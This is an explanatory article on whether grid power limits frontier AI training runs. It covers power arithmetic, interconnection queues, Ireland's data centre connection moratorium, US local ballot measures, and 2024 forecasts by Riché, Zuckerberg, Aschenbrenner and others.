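# Grid power as the predicted limit on frontier AI training runs

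## How a training run becomes a demand on the power grid

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It usually takes weeks or months in a data center, a building full of specialized chips. The largest runs have grown enormously since 2010, and so has the electricity they draw. From 2024 on, forecasters and AI executives predicted that the electricity grid would stop that growth before the supply of chips or training data did. They expected single training sites to stop growing at a few gigawatts by the late 2020s, because grid connections, transmission lines and power plants take years to complete.

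Judging those predictions requires some arithmetic and a little knowledge of how grids work. It also requires care with the phrase "power is the limit", which people have used to make at least three different claims.

### Power, energy and computation

Power, measured in watts, is the rate of energy use. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. National statistics usually count energy per year, in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million megawatt-hours. The argument about training runs is mostly about power, because utilities have to size their lines and transformers for the most a customer may draw at one moment, and a yearly total is a poor guide to that peak.

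Annual energy use is hard to convert into grid capacity because data center operators request far more capacity than they use on average, to leave a large margin for equipment failures and maintenance. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. They also estimate that data centers use around 50% of their requested capacity, but warn that the evidence for this is thin. At that rate, the same data centers would have about 44 GW of grid connections, so 22 GW and 44 GW can both be correct, the first for average use and the second for grid capacity.

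Capacity figures can also be ambiguous because some refer to IT power and others to facility power. IT power is the capacity for the computing hardware alone. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is commonly 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. A "1 GW data center" may therefore have a full gigawatt for its computers, or only about 0.7 GW. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, broke down the overhead, starting from the power used by the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing. The other parts of each server multiply that power by 1.53, network switches and management machines multiply the result by 1.14, and the building multiplies it by 1.4 at peak. The product is 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 40% of what the facility draws.

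Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is the rate at which it performs those operations, in FLOP per second, just as power is the rate at which energy is used.

### One run, worked through

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. In an August 2024 report, Epoch AI calculated the power demand from this hardware. Each GPU is rated at 700 watts, which rises to about 1,700 watts at peak with its share of servers, networking and cooling. Multiplying by 16,000 gives 27 MW of facility power, roughly the average consumption of 23,000 American households. The December 2025 factors would put the IT power, which excludes the building's overhead, at about 20 MW, though Epoch AI took those factors from a newer Nvidia system.

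The run performed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 16,000 of them running at full speed for 72 days would have done about 10²⁶. The actual run achieved about 40% of that. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, gives 30 to 40% as typical. It also puts the Llama run at 90 days, which would lower the share to 32%. The 27 MW figure is the same either way because it depends on the number of chips, not on how long they ran.

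These quantities fit together in one formula:

power = training compute ÷ (run length × share of peak speed achieved × peak operations per second per watt)

For Llama, the run length is 6.2 million seconds, the share is 0.40, and an H100, including its overhead, delivers about 5.9 × 10¹¹ operations per second per watt. With these values, the formula gives the expected 27 million watts.

At full draw for all 72 days, the cluster would have used only about 47,000 megawatt-hours, roughly one part in 4,000 of what US data centers consumed in 2024. A country can easily supply that much energy over ten weeks. It is harder to supply tens, hundreds or thousands of megawatts around the clock at one site, starting on a given date.

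### Why the power roughly doubles each year

Developers make runs larger because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. EPRI estimates that compute for the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly because several terms in the denominator of the formula have also grown.

The amount of work AI chips do per watt rose by about 40% a year across nine widely used chips, and by 26% a year across a broader set of 47. A more efficient chip can still draw more power. Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, but it is rated at 1,000 watts, compared with the H100's 700.

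The power a training run needs also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit numbers, so switching to 8-bit would in theory halve the power for a given amount of compute. EPRI doubted that developers would get the full benefit, since less precise numbers can make training work less well.

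Training runs have also grown longer, by 26% a year since 2010 among notable models. Spreading the same computation over more days takes fewer chips and therefore less power, though it saves no energy. Run length cannot keep growing at this rate for long. By one calculation that EPRI cites, a run should never exceed 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would finish at the same time with a better model.

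EPRI calculates that if compute grows 4 times a year, run length 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, then power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27 times a year. This is close to the growth it finds from the hardware behind the ten largest models at each date, which is 2.1 times a year over 15 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, trained on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. Two years later, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 took about 150 MW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the trend as roughly a doubling every year. At 2.1 times a year, power rises tenfold in little more than three years, which is how forecasters got from the runs of 2025 to several gigawatts by 2030.

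EPRI warns against relying too heavily on this division because the factors influence one another. If training runs stop getting longer, developers might build larger clusters to keep compute on trend, or they might accept slower growth in compute. A large gain in efficiency would not necessarily lower electricity demand, since a developer with a fixed power supply would probably use more efficient chips to train a larger model on the same number of megawatts.

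### A data center is not a training run

The capacity of a site does not match the size of a training run one to one, according to EPRI. Readers often confuse the two because news reports usually give the site's capacity. A run may occupy only part of a data center, and when the run ends, the owner moves the chips to other work because they cost too much to leave idle. Amazon, for example, plans a campus of about 2 GW for the AI developer Anthropic. The campus could reportedly hold one enormous run, but it may be used to train smaller models or to answer users' requests. A single run can also spread over several sites, as some of Google's have.

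The AI industry uses much of its computing for work other than training. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for customers). Most research and development compute also goes to work that is never released. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of this compute at each of three developers, including OpenAI.

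In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power at the same time. Grok 4's training run, at 150 MW, was only 0.5% of that. A gigawatt campus may make a gigawatt run possible, but its existence doesn't mean anyone has carried one out.

### How electricity reaches a large user

A power plant generates electricity, and transformers raise its voltage so that transmission lines can carry it long distances with small losses. Transformers at a substation near the customer then lower the voltage. Homes and shops get their power from a local distribution network, while a very large data center usually connects to the transmission system through a substation built for it. Any part of this chain can run short of capacity, because lines and transformers overheat above a certain load and the region's plants must meet its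 demand at every moment. Planners therefore count firm capacity, the supply that a grid operator can rely on at times of peak demand. Headroom is the firm capacity left after subtracting peak demand and the required reserve.

A company that wants to draw hundreds of megawatts needs a connection agreement, a contract that sets how much power it may take, from what date and on what terms. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *From Grid to Chip*. The developer notifies the grid operator of its plans, and the two agree on a way to connect. Both then build what the agreement requires and test the connection before the site starts work. To check for spare capacity, the operator generally subtracts what it has already promised to others from what its lines and substations can carry, then compares the remainder with the new customer's maximum draw during the annual peak.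 If the remainder is too small, the customer waits for upgrades. This check does not account for customers willing to cut back during those few hours, which later proposals for flexible connections aim to correct. Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data center, and the grid's side of the work can take several times as long.

AI training is also difficult for grids to supply, because grids rely on customers reaching peak demand at different times. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that the individual peaks of households on a local line add up to 1.4 to 3 times the line's actual peak. The GPUs in a training cluster, however, work in lockstep and pause together, for instance to save progress, so the site's demand can jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts within a second. Data centers before the AI boom typically drew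 under 100 MW, and their demand followed the slow daily rhythm of their users. For a training campus, the utility has to plan for the full load and its sudden swings at a single substation.

### Two queues

Grid operators keep two waiting lists, which people often confuse in public debate. The generator queue is for proposed power plants awaiting permission to supply electricity to the grid, and the large-load queue is for big users, such as data centers, waiting to draw electricity from it.

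Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes how a power plant moves through the generator queue. The grid operator models the grid at peak demand with the new plant added and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to stay in the queue. If it stays, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes a second cost. The two then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. When a developer drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000.

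The queue for large loads is younger and less orderly than the one for power plants. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States has no standard procedure for connecting large loads and no agreed definition of "large". ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, applies its rules from 20 MW, while the Southwest Power Pool, the operator to its north, starts at 10 or 50 MW depending on the voltage. Engineers studying a power plant's connection mainly ask whether the grid can deliver its output to customers, but for a data center they look more closely at reliability at the site and how fast its demand rises and falls.

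Neither list is a forecast of what will be built, because a data center can go almost anywhere with electricity and a good internet connection, and developers file requests in several places and build where they get an answer first. Powell and colleagues cite some analysts who think there are as many as ten requests for every data center that will be built. In October 2025, data center requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, totaled 143.5 GW, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. Utilities treat these requests differently in their demand forecasts. Of 24 that answered an EPRI survey, 10 counted the full requested capacity, 8 counted part of it and 6 left it out.

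Confusing the waiting list for new power plants with the one for data centers matters most when someone quotes a waiting time. The average of about five years in Epoch AI's 2024 report is for new power plants, so it doesn't measure how long a data center will wait to connect. The two lists do affect each other. If new plants cannot connect while demand rises, the region has less spare capacity and the grid operator has less to offer the next data center. A company that builds behind-the-meter power, generated and used on its own site, can avoid both lists for a while, but it may still want the grid for backup or to sell surplus electricity.

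### Three meanings of "power is the limit"

A binding limit is the input that, if increased alone, would allow a larger training run than is now feasible. Suppose a developer can buy enough chips to use 2 GW but can get only 1 GW of electricity. Power is then the binding limit, and more chips would go unused. With 3 GW, the developer would be limited by chips instead. In this simple picture, only one input is the binding limit at a time, and which one it is can change within months.

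Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". That could mean that power limits the size of training runs, delays them, or makes them more expensive, and each claim requires different evidence.

The boldest claim is that there is a cap, a size above which no site or practical group of sites can supply the power for a run at all within the period in question. A single run above that size during the period would refute this claim.

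Under the delay claim, the large run still happens, but later than it would have with power on hand. For a company in a race, this may be nearly as bad as not doing the run at all. Power Magazine wrote in 2026 that a wait of several years for utility service "can function like a denial". If the power of the largest runs would otherwise rise 2.2 times a year, a two-year delay leaves developers with runs about one-fifth the size they had planned for that date. Someone looking only at that date could easily mistake the delay for a cap.

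The cost claim is the weakest of the three. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated what developers would pay if they had to fund new gas plants to run their chips. Building the plants would cost $1,500 to $4,000 per H100, with carbon capture at the upper end, and operating them would cost about $2,000 more. An H100 cost around $30,000, so even the most expensive option would add only about 20%. Epoch AI expected that share to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were becoming more efficient. Ostrovsky similarly argues that a company able to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

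Power costs little relative to chips, which counts against a cap on training runs only to the extent that paying more gets developers power sooner. Epoch AI still named power as the constraint likely to bind first, citing the long waits to get transmission lines, grid connections and transformers into service. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity but too few grid connections. That supports a prediction of delay, but predicting a cap would also require evidence that developers cannot avoid the queue by generating their own power, moving to a region with spare capacity or splitting a run between sites.

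## Connection moratoria, from Dublin in 2021 to American states in 2026

Some grid operators and governments stopped granting data centers new grid connections or permits in certain areas years before forecasters named power as the limit on AI training. Such a halt, whether formal or in effect, is called a connection moratorium. The one that began around Dublin in 2021 is a useful case because official meter readings show what happened to electricity use afterward.

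### Why Dublin ran out of room

Ireland's data centers gathered around Dublin largely because the city's power lines had spare capacity. According to *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) by EirGrid, the company that runs the Irish transmission system, the country built several high-voltage circuits into and around the capital in the 1970s and 1980s, including two 400-kilovolt lines from the Moneypoint power station on the west coast. Data center developers later took up this capacity. EirGrid signed contracts for about 2 GW of data centers, mostly in greater Dublin, without much new grid construction.

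That is a lot for a small grid. Peak demand for the whole island, including Northern Ireland, is about 7.5 GW, less than a tenth of the Texas record. The island also has no alternating-current link to the rest of Europe, so it has to absorb disturbances largely on its own. Some Irish data centers have abruptly cut their demand when the voltage dipped, pushing the entire grid's frequency off its normal value. EirGrid warns that the fluctuating demand of AI data centers could pose a further risk.

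### The rules of November 2021

By 2021 data centers were using 14% of Ireland's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. In June of that year the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), opened a consultation on how to limit the strain on the grid. Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications* lists three options: setting tests for each application, pausing new construction, or doing nothing, which the regulator expected to lead to shortages. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the regulator rejected a formal moratorium because it would have contradicted government policy.

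The regulator chose the tests, and on November 23, 2021 it directed the grid companies to apply them. The companies had to consider whether a site was in a "constrained" part of the grid, where capacity was short, whether the developer could bring its own generation, and whether the site could cut consumption on request. The rules covered unsigned connection contracts, as Capacity Media's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland's 23bn data centre market* reported. Even the earlier proposal had put more than 30 promised connections in doubt, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*.

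Developers could still apply for a grid connection, but EirGrid told the industry that it would offer no new connection agreements in the greater Dublin region until 2028 at the earliest. Industry sources quoted in Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid* called this an "effective moratorium".

### Electricity use during the halt

Data centers went on using more electricity every year. These are the meter readings from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the CSO:

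| Year | Data center use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, while all other customers together used only about 3% more. Data centre use kept growing because the halt applied to new contracts, so companies that already held contracts could keep building and installing computers. Their 2025 consumption works out to an average draw of about 875 MW, well under half of the 2 GW under contract.

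Growth in consumption slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025. The halt may have contributed, but operators filling their contracted sites more slowly would produce the same slowdown in the meter readings. A refusal in 2022 would take years to affect consumption, because the refused site would have taken that long to build and fill.

The regulator, the CRU, expects data center demand to keep growing from existing contracts alone. It cites an EirGrid forecast that demand will rise from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of the national total. The 2025 figure looks high, since the statistics office metered only 7.7 TWh that year. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the two count. The statistics office has no ready-made list of data centers and identifies them through name searches, industry reports and checks on heavy users.

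### The policy of December 2025

On December 12, 2025, the regulator replaced the 2021 direction with a policy meant to give data centers a way to connect to the grid again. Its main conditions depend on a site's maximum import capacity, which is the most power the site may draw. *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes these conditions in detail.

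A data center of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more must provide generation or storage, on or electrically near its site, that matches its full import capacity. This plant must have its own grid connection and sell into the wholesale market. Its capacity is counted after "derating", a discount for the times when it may be unavailable. If the discount were 10%, a 100 MW data center would need about 111 MW of generators. The data center may not draw its full power until the plant is running, and if the plant later proves unreliable, the grid company will cut the site's import capacity. Sites between 1 and 10 megavolt-amperes have a similar obligation but may put the generator behind their own meter.

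A site in either size class must also, within six years of switching on, meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland. A site drawing a steady 100 MW would need an average of 80 MW of renewable output. If that came from wind farms averaging 30% of their maximum output, the developer would have to support about 270 MW of new turbines.

These conditions deal with the shortage of generation. EirGrid thinks a data center that brings a matching power plant should not make the national supply less secure. The conditions don't deal with the shortage of capacity in Dublin's network, where the requirement to bring generation creates another obstacle. When a fault occurs on a line, every nearby generator feeds current into it, and circuit breakers have to interrupt that current. In Dublin the possible fault currents already exceed what some of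 the equipment can safely handle. EirGrid therefore cannot accept more generators on the city's 110- and 220-kilovolt networks until it has reinforced the 400-kilovolt one. Until then, a large data center in Dublin can't connect either, because it must have a generator nearby.

For this reason, EirGrid's May 2026 overview classes greater Dublin as "fully constrained". The company sees room for perhaps 50 to 100 MW each around Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in all. This could be larger where renewable plants share a connection point with the data center. Many substations around these cities already have years of other work scheduled, and EirGrid advises developers to assume that new connections will be possible only from the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in a further 6 GW.

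In its first year, the new policy produced an application procedure but did not reopen Dublin to new data centre connections. EirGrid issued the procedure on May 20, 2026, seven weeks after the regulator's deadline. Developers must obtain full planning permission for the accompanying power plant before applying, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026). In October 2026 an industry lobbyist was still complaining that connection delays deterred investors, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026).

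Environmental groups object to the policy for the opposite reason. In April 2026 Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth took the regulator to the High Court. ClientEarth argues in *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) that the rules breach Irish and European law and would tie the country to expensive, high-emission gas for years. At the hearing in November the regulator's lawyers denied any breach and argued that its main role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). A victory for the groups would probably make connections harder to get.

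### Amsterdam, Singapore and northern Virginia

Three other well-known halts had different causes. In July 2019 Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers for about a year because land was scarce and the local electricity network was filling up, although the Netherlands as a whole had enough generation. The municipalities, not the grid company, imposed the pause, and they later replaced it with limits on where data centers could be built and how much power they could use.

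Singapore's government also stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers were using about 7% of the country's electricity, nearly all of which comes from imported gas, and the government had climate targets to meet. The country was short of land and low-carbon generation. The government reopened applications in 2022 and the next year allotted about 80 MW to four winning bids, so a developer's chances depended on how the government chose to ration power.

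Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In July 2022 the utility Dominion Energy told developers in eastern Loudoun County that it might not be able to fully serve new sites until 2025 or 2026. Dominion had enough generation, but the high-voltage lines into the area could not carry enough power. Within months the utility resumed some connections while it built new lines.

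Dublin was short of both generation and power lines, and the regulator chose its 2021 rules with both shortages in mind. A developer that is refused a connection can relieve a shortage of generation by bringing its own power plant, but if the lines are full, it has to wait for new ones, go elsewhere or do without the grid. Irish government policy discourages data centers that run off-grid mainly on fossil fuel.

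All four halts began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the sites they blocked were for cloud services. Cloud operators want to be close to their customers and their other data centers. Training needs this proximity less, so a developer that cannot train a model in Dublin can train it on another continent. While greater Dublin was closed to new contracts, the power draw of the largest training runs rose from 22 MW for GPT-4 to 150 MW for Grok 4.

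These cases show that a grid operator can turn data centers away for years, even in a rich country that wants the investment. They are weak evidence that grid power caps training runs, because the largest runs grew elsewhere. They are also weak evidence that developers will always find another site, because many grids could fit in a 22 MW cluster but far fewer could supply several gigawatts in one place. A 1 GW campus running at full power for a year would use more electricity than all of Ireland's data centers did in 2025. EirGrid sees some room in three Irish cities, but the capacity it estimates for each would not have been enough for Grok 4's training run.

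### The American votes of November 2026

In the United States, much of the resistance in 2026 came from residents. On November 3, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers, of which CNBC counted 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The others were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin. Overall, 77% of voters opposed data center development, and citizens rather than elected officials had initiated more than half of the measures.

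Mahoney writes that voters in the other places either banned data centers or halted all planned ones, which probably overstates the legal effect. He links to Redbud Consulting's list *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), whose criteria cover bans but also megawatt caps, referendums on the zoning of particular sites, agreements with developers, rules requiring voters' approval for future projects, and advisory questions, which are usually nonbinding. A megawatt cap might allow a small data center but exclude a training campus, so it could matter more for AI than its wording suggests.

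Data centers in these towns mainly lacked local consent. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity costs and local control. An organizer who went door to door in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. New transmission lines would not necessarily change these voters' minds, especially if the cost ended up on their bills. A construction ban also rules out data centers with on-site power, which a refused grid connection usually does not.

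Still, each measure applies only in the town or county that passed it. The country has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, and a developer turned away by one can try another. The 77% is also a poor guide to how the rest of the country would vote, because a question usually reaches the ballot where residents are already fighting a project or fear one. A statewide moratorium would be a more serious obstacle because it could block access to the spare capacity of entire utilities at once.

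Local opposition can also delay a developer without producing a ban. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) lists local opposition, along with shortages of equipment and skilled labor, as a threat to even high-profile projects backed by large technology companies. This is stronger evidence that developers face delays than that training runs face a cap. In Memphis, Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from xAI's data center and the lack of public oversight, but the company still trained Grok 3 and Grok 4.

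## The first predictions of a power ceiling, spring and summer 2024

The moratoria in Dublin and elsewhere held up data centers of every kind. In early 2024, when the largest known training clusters drew only tens of megawatts, people began to predict that electricity would hold back AI training in particular. Most of them expected it to delay training, and hardly anyone expected it to impose a cap. Some were mainly asking governments to make power plants and power lines easier to build.

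### Riché's one-in-three forecast

Most of these predictions came from executives answering questions, who rarely gave a size, a date and a probability together. An exception is Maxime Riché's *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, posted in April 2024 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs used for the most advanced training runs would slow significantly right after GPT-5, which was then OpenAI's next major model.

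He started from GPT-4, which he thought had used 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs. At about 1 kW per chip, including overhead, they would have drawn 15 to 25 MW, a range that includes EPRI's later estimate of 22 MW. He then assumed that GPT-5 would need ten times as many chips, or up to 250,000, drawing about 250 MW. The largest data center he could find drew 150 MW. Another tenfold increase would require 2.5 million chips and 2.5 GW. No such site existed, and he expected one to take years to build.

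If it took four years, the number of chips would grow tenfold, or about 1.8 times a year. Riché also assumed that better software made training 1.7 times more efficient each year and better hardware 1.3 times. Multiplied together, these three rates mean that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing, would grow 4 times a year. He put its growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 22 times a year if spending had grown as fast as he guessed it had since ChatGPT, or 6.2 times a year if spending had kept growing at its older pace.

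Even if he was right, effective compute would still quadruple every year. He also considered a case in which GPT-5 helped researchers enough to double the pace of software and hardware progress. Growth would then be about 8.8 times a year, faster than before ChatGPT. He was therefore predicting a delay, which better software might hide. The four-year figure is also uncertain. It matches the reported schedule of a $100 billion data center that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning for 2028, which he cited, but a company's schedule depends on its money and confidence as well as on the grid.

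The argument also holds only if all the chips must be in one place, which was a common view at the time. Dylan Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, wrote that a lack of data center capacity was holding back AI, especially training, because GPUs generally had to be close together for fast networking. But commenters on Riché's post pointed out that Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. Riché added a note that his claim was likely wrong, since multi-site training seemed to be solved, and cut his probability from 33% to 15%.

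Later evidence supports the correction. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models also trained in more than one data center. The distances between the sites are not public, which matters because two buildings a few kilometers apart may depend on the same overloaded power lines. Riché asked the commenters whether the method would still work for a far larger model spread over 20 data centers, which could not be determined from Gemini Ultra's training.

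Tying the forecast to GPT-5 caused a separate problem. He had warned that the model might be smaller than he assumed, and it was. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and attributed this to competition and a lack of time. A pause in the growth of training runs around GPT-5 would therefore be poor evidence of a power shortage.

### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg

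Riché thought that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were basically making his argument in public interviews. Only Zuckerberg came close to it.

Speaking at Davos in January 2024 about the energy that future AI would need, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*, 2024). He named nuclear fusion and much cheaper solar power with storage as candidates. Taken literally, his statement describes a cap, but he gave no size or date, and he was talking about AI's total demand, which could outgrow the supply while individual training runs kept getting larger. He also had a financial interest in such breakthroughs, having put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021. Sloan (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot*, reports that he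 also had stakes in the nuclear startup Oklo and the solar startup Exowatt.

At a Bosch conference around the start of March 2024, Musk predicted a shortage of transformers and then one of electricity, so that in 2025 companies "just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips", as New Atlas' *Elon Musk* reported. This prediction, too, was about all AI chips together, and some could stand idle while one developer still had enough power for a record training run. In January 2026 Musk still expected the shortage in the future, "maybe even later this year", according to Fortune (2026).

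In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that energy would limit the growth of training clusters. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, that the GPU shortage was easing and that companies would run into energy constraints before further spending stopped being worthwhile. He said that large data centers at the time drew 50 to 100 MW, and a big one perhaps 150 MW. Much larger ones would need new power plants and transmission lines across other people's land, which were heavily regulated and took many years to build. Nobody had yet built a 1 GW data center. He thought it was "only a matter of time" but did not expect it to happen the next year.

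Patel asked whether the limit was a shortage of money, and what would change with a trillion dollars. Zuckerberg answered that the problem was time. This is a delay claim, and it rules out the cost claim in the short run because more money would not get a developer power sooner. When Patel suggested spreading a training run across several places, Zuckerberg said that how this would work was a big question.

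Headlines made Zuckerberg's remarks sound firmer than they were. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that he had "confirmed" energy as the largest bottleneck to building AI data centers. Tom's Hardware titled its article *AI GPU bottleneck has eased, but now power will constrain AI growth*. Zuckerberg did say that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, but the headlines left out that he expected someone to build the gigawatt site.

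### Aschenbrenner's 100 GW and the gas to supply it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected the growth of training compute from GPT-4 to the end of the decade. The first four columns below are his. The last column starts from GPT-4's 22 MW and multiplies it by 2.1 each year, the growth rate EPRI found in the largest models' hardware.

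| Year | Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Cost | Aschenbrenner's power | Power at 2.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 22 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 97 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 430 MW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 8.3 GW |

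The two power estimates for 2030, 100 GW and 8 GW, differ by a factor of about twelve. Aschenbrenner had power growing as fast as compute, about 3.2 times a year, because he assumed a constant 1 kilowatt per H100 equivalent. By the estimate he cited, an H100 needed about 1.4 kilowatts including overhead, so he made some allowance for better chips. But he did not assume that efficiency would keep improving each year or that training runs would get longer. He called his numbers rough, but they matter for his conclusion, since a 100 GW cluster would use more than 20% of American electricity production and an 8 GW cluster less than 2%.

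Aschenbrenner wrote that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply and was already the binding one for the 1 GW and 10 GW clusters. There was little spare capacity, existing contracts tied up much of it for years, and a large nuclear plant took a decade to build. He still argued that the United States could supply even the 100 GW cluster with natural gas, so he was not predicting a hard limit.

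The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He estimated that this could fuel just under 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which also use the heat of the exhaust. To power the 100 GW cluster, he proposed about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months. That is slightly too few by his own figures. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day each, 1,200 wells would produce a third as much gas as the two fields did, enough for about 83 GW from combined-cycle plants. Drilling the additional wells needed would take only about two more months, so the error barely weakens his argument.

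Aschenbrenner expected generators and turbines to be a bigger problem than fuel. Still, he thought that $100 billion would pay for 100 GW of gas plants, a tenth of what the cluster would cost, and that developers could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. The two-year estimate looks like the weak point. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with seeing the power shortage early but reports that waits for the largest gas turbines later reached six years.

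Aschenbrenner called the barriers to building in America "entirely self-made" and blamed climate commitments, slow permits, utility regulation and environmental review. He asked the government to accept gas or, failing that, to deregulate broadly enough for large solar, battery, nuclear and geothermal projects. If it did neither, he expected developers to build in the Middle East and do the big training runs there, where he feared that autocratic governments might steal the models or seize the data centers. He added in a footnote that finding the power would be much easier if a run could be spread over 100 locations, an option that Riché's commenters had also pointed to.

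He has since gained a financial interest in the subject. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he was running a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's principles, and that the fund's latest filings showed large bets on power generation.

### Where the 5 GW figure came from

The 5 GW site was first discussed publicly as something customers wanted. On March 29, 2024, Gardizy and Efrati of The Information, in *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer*, described plans for an American data center with millions of chips, which Microsoft would probably finance. They cited three people who had taken part in private conversations about it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*, the companies discussed opening it in 2028 and expanding it by 2030, when it might need up to 5 GW. A smaller machine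 costing about $10 billion would come first, in 2026.

DatacenterDynamics described the plan as at an early stage, with nuclear power among the options, and Microsoft's decision would depend partly on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its models. The 5 GW figure was therefore an estimate of what the companies might want at full size, and nobody had shown whether a grid could supply it. OpenAI later gave the Stargate name to a group of separate American sites, whose progress Epoch AI was following in 2026.

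In a June 2024 interview, John Ketchum, the chief executive of the large American wind and solar developer NextEra Energy, said that technology companies were asking him for sites that could take 5 GW, as much as the city of Miami uses (reproduced in EnergyNow's *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities*, 2024). He said a 5 GW site would take some work to find, but some places in the United States could fit 1 GW. A 5 GW site would need new wind and solar farms, batteries and a grid connection. Gas was also possible, he said, if he wanted to "pay double".

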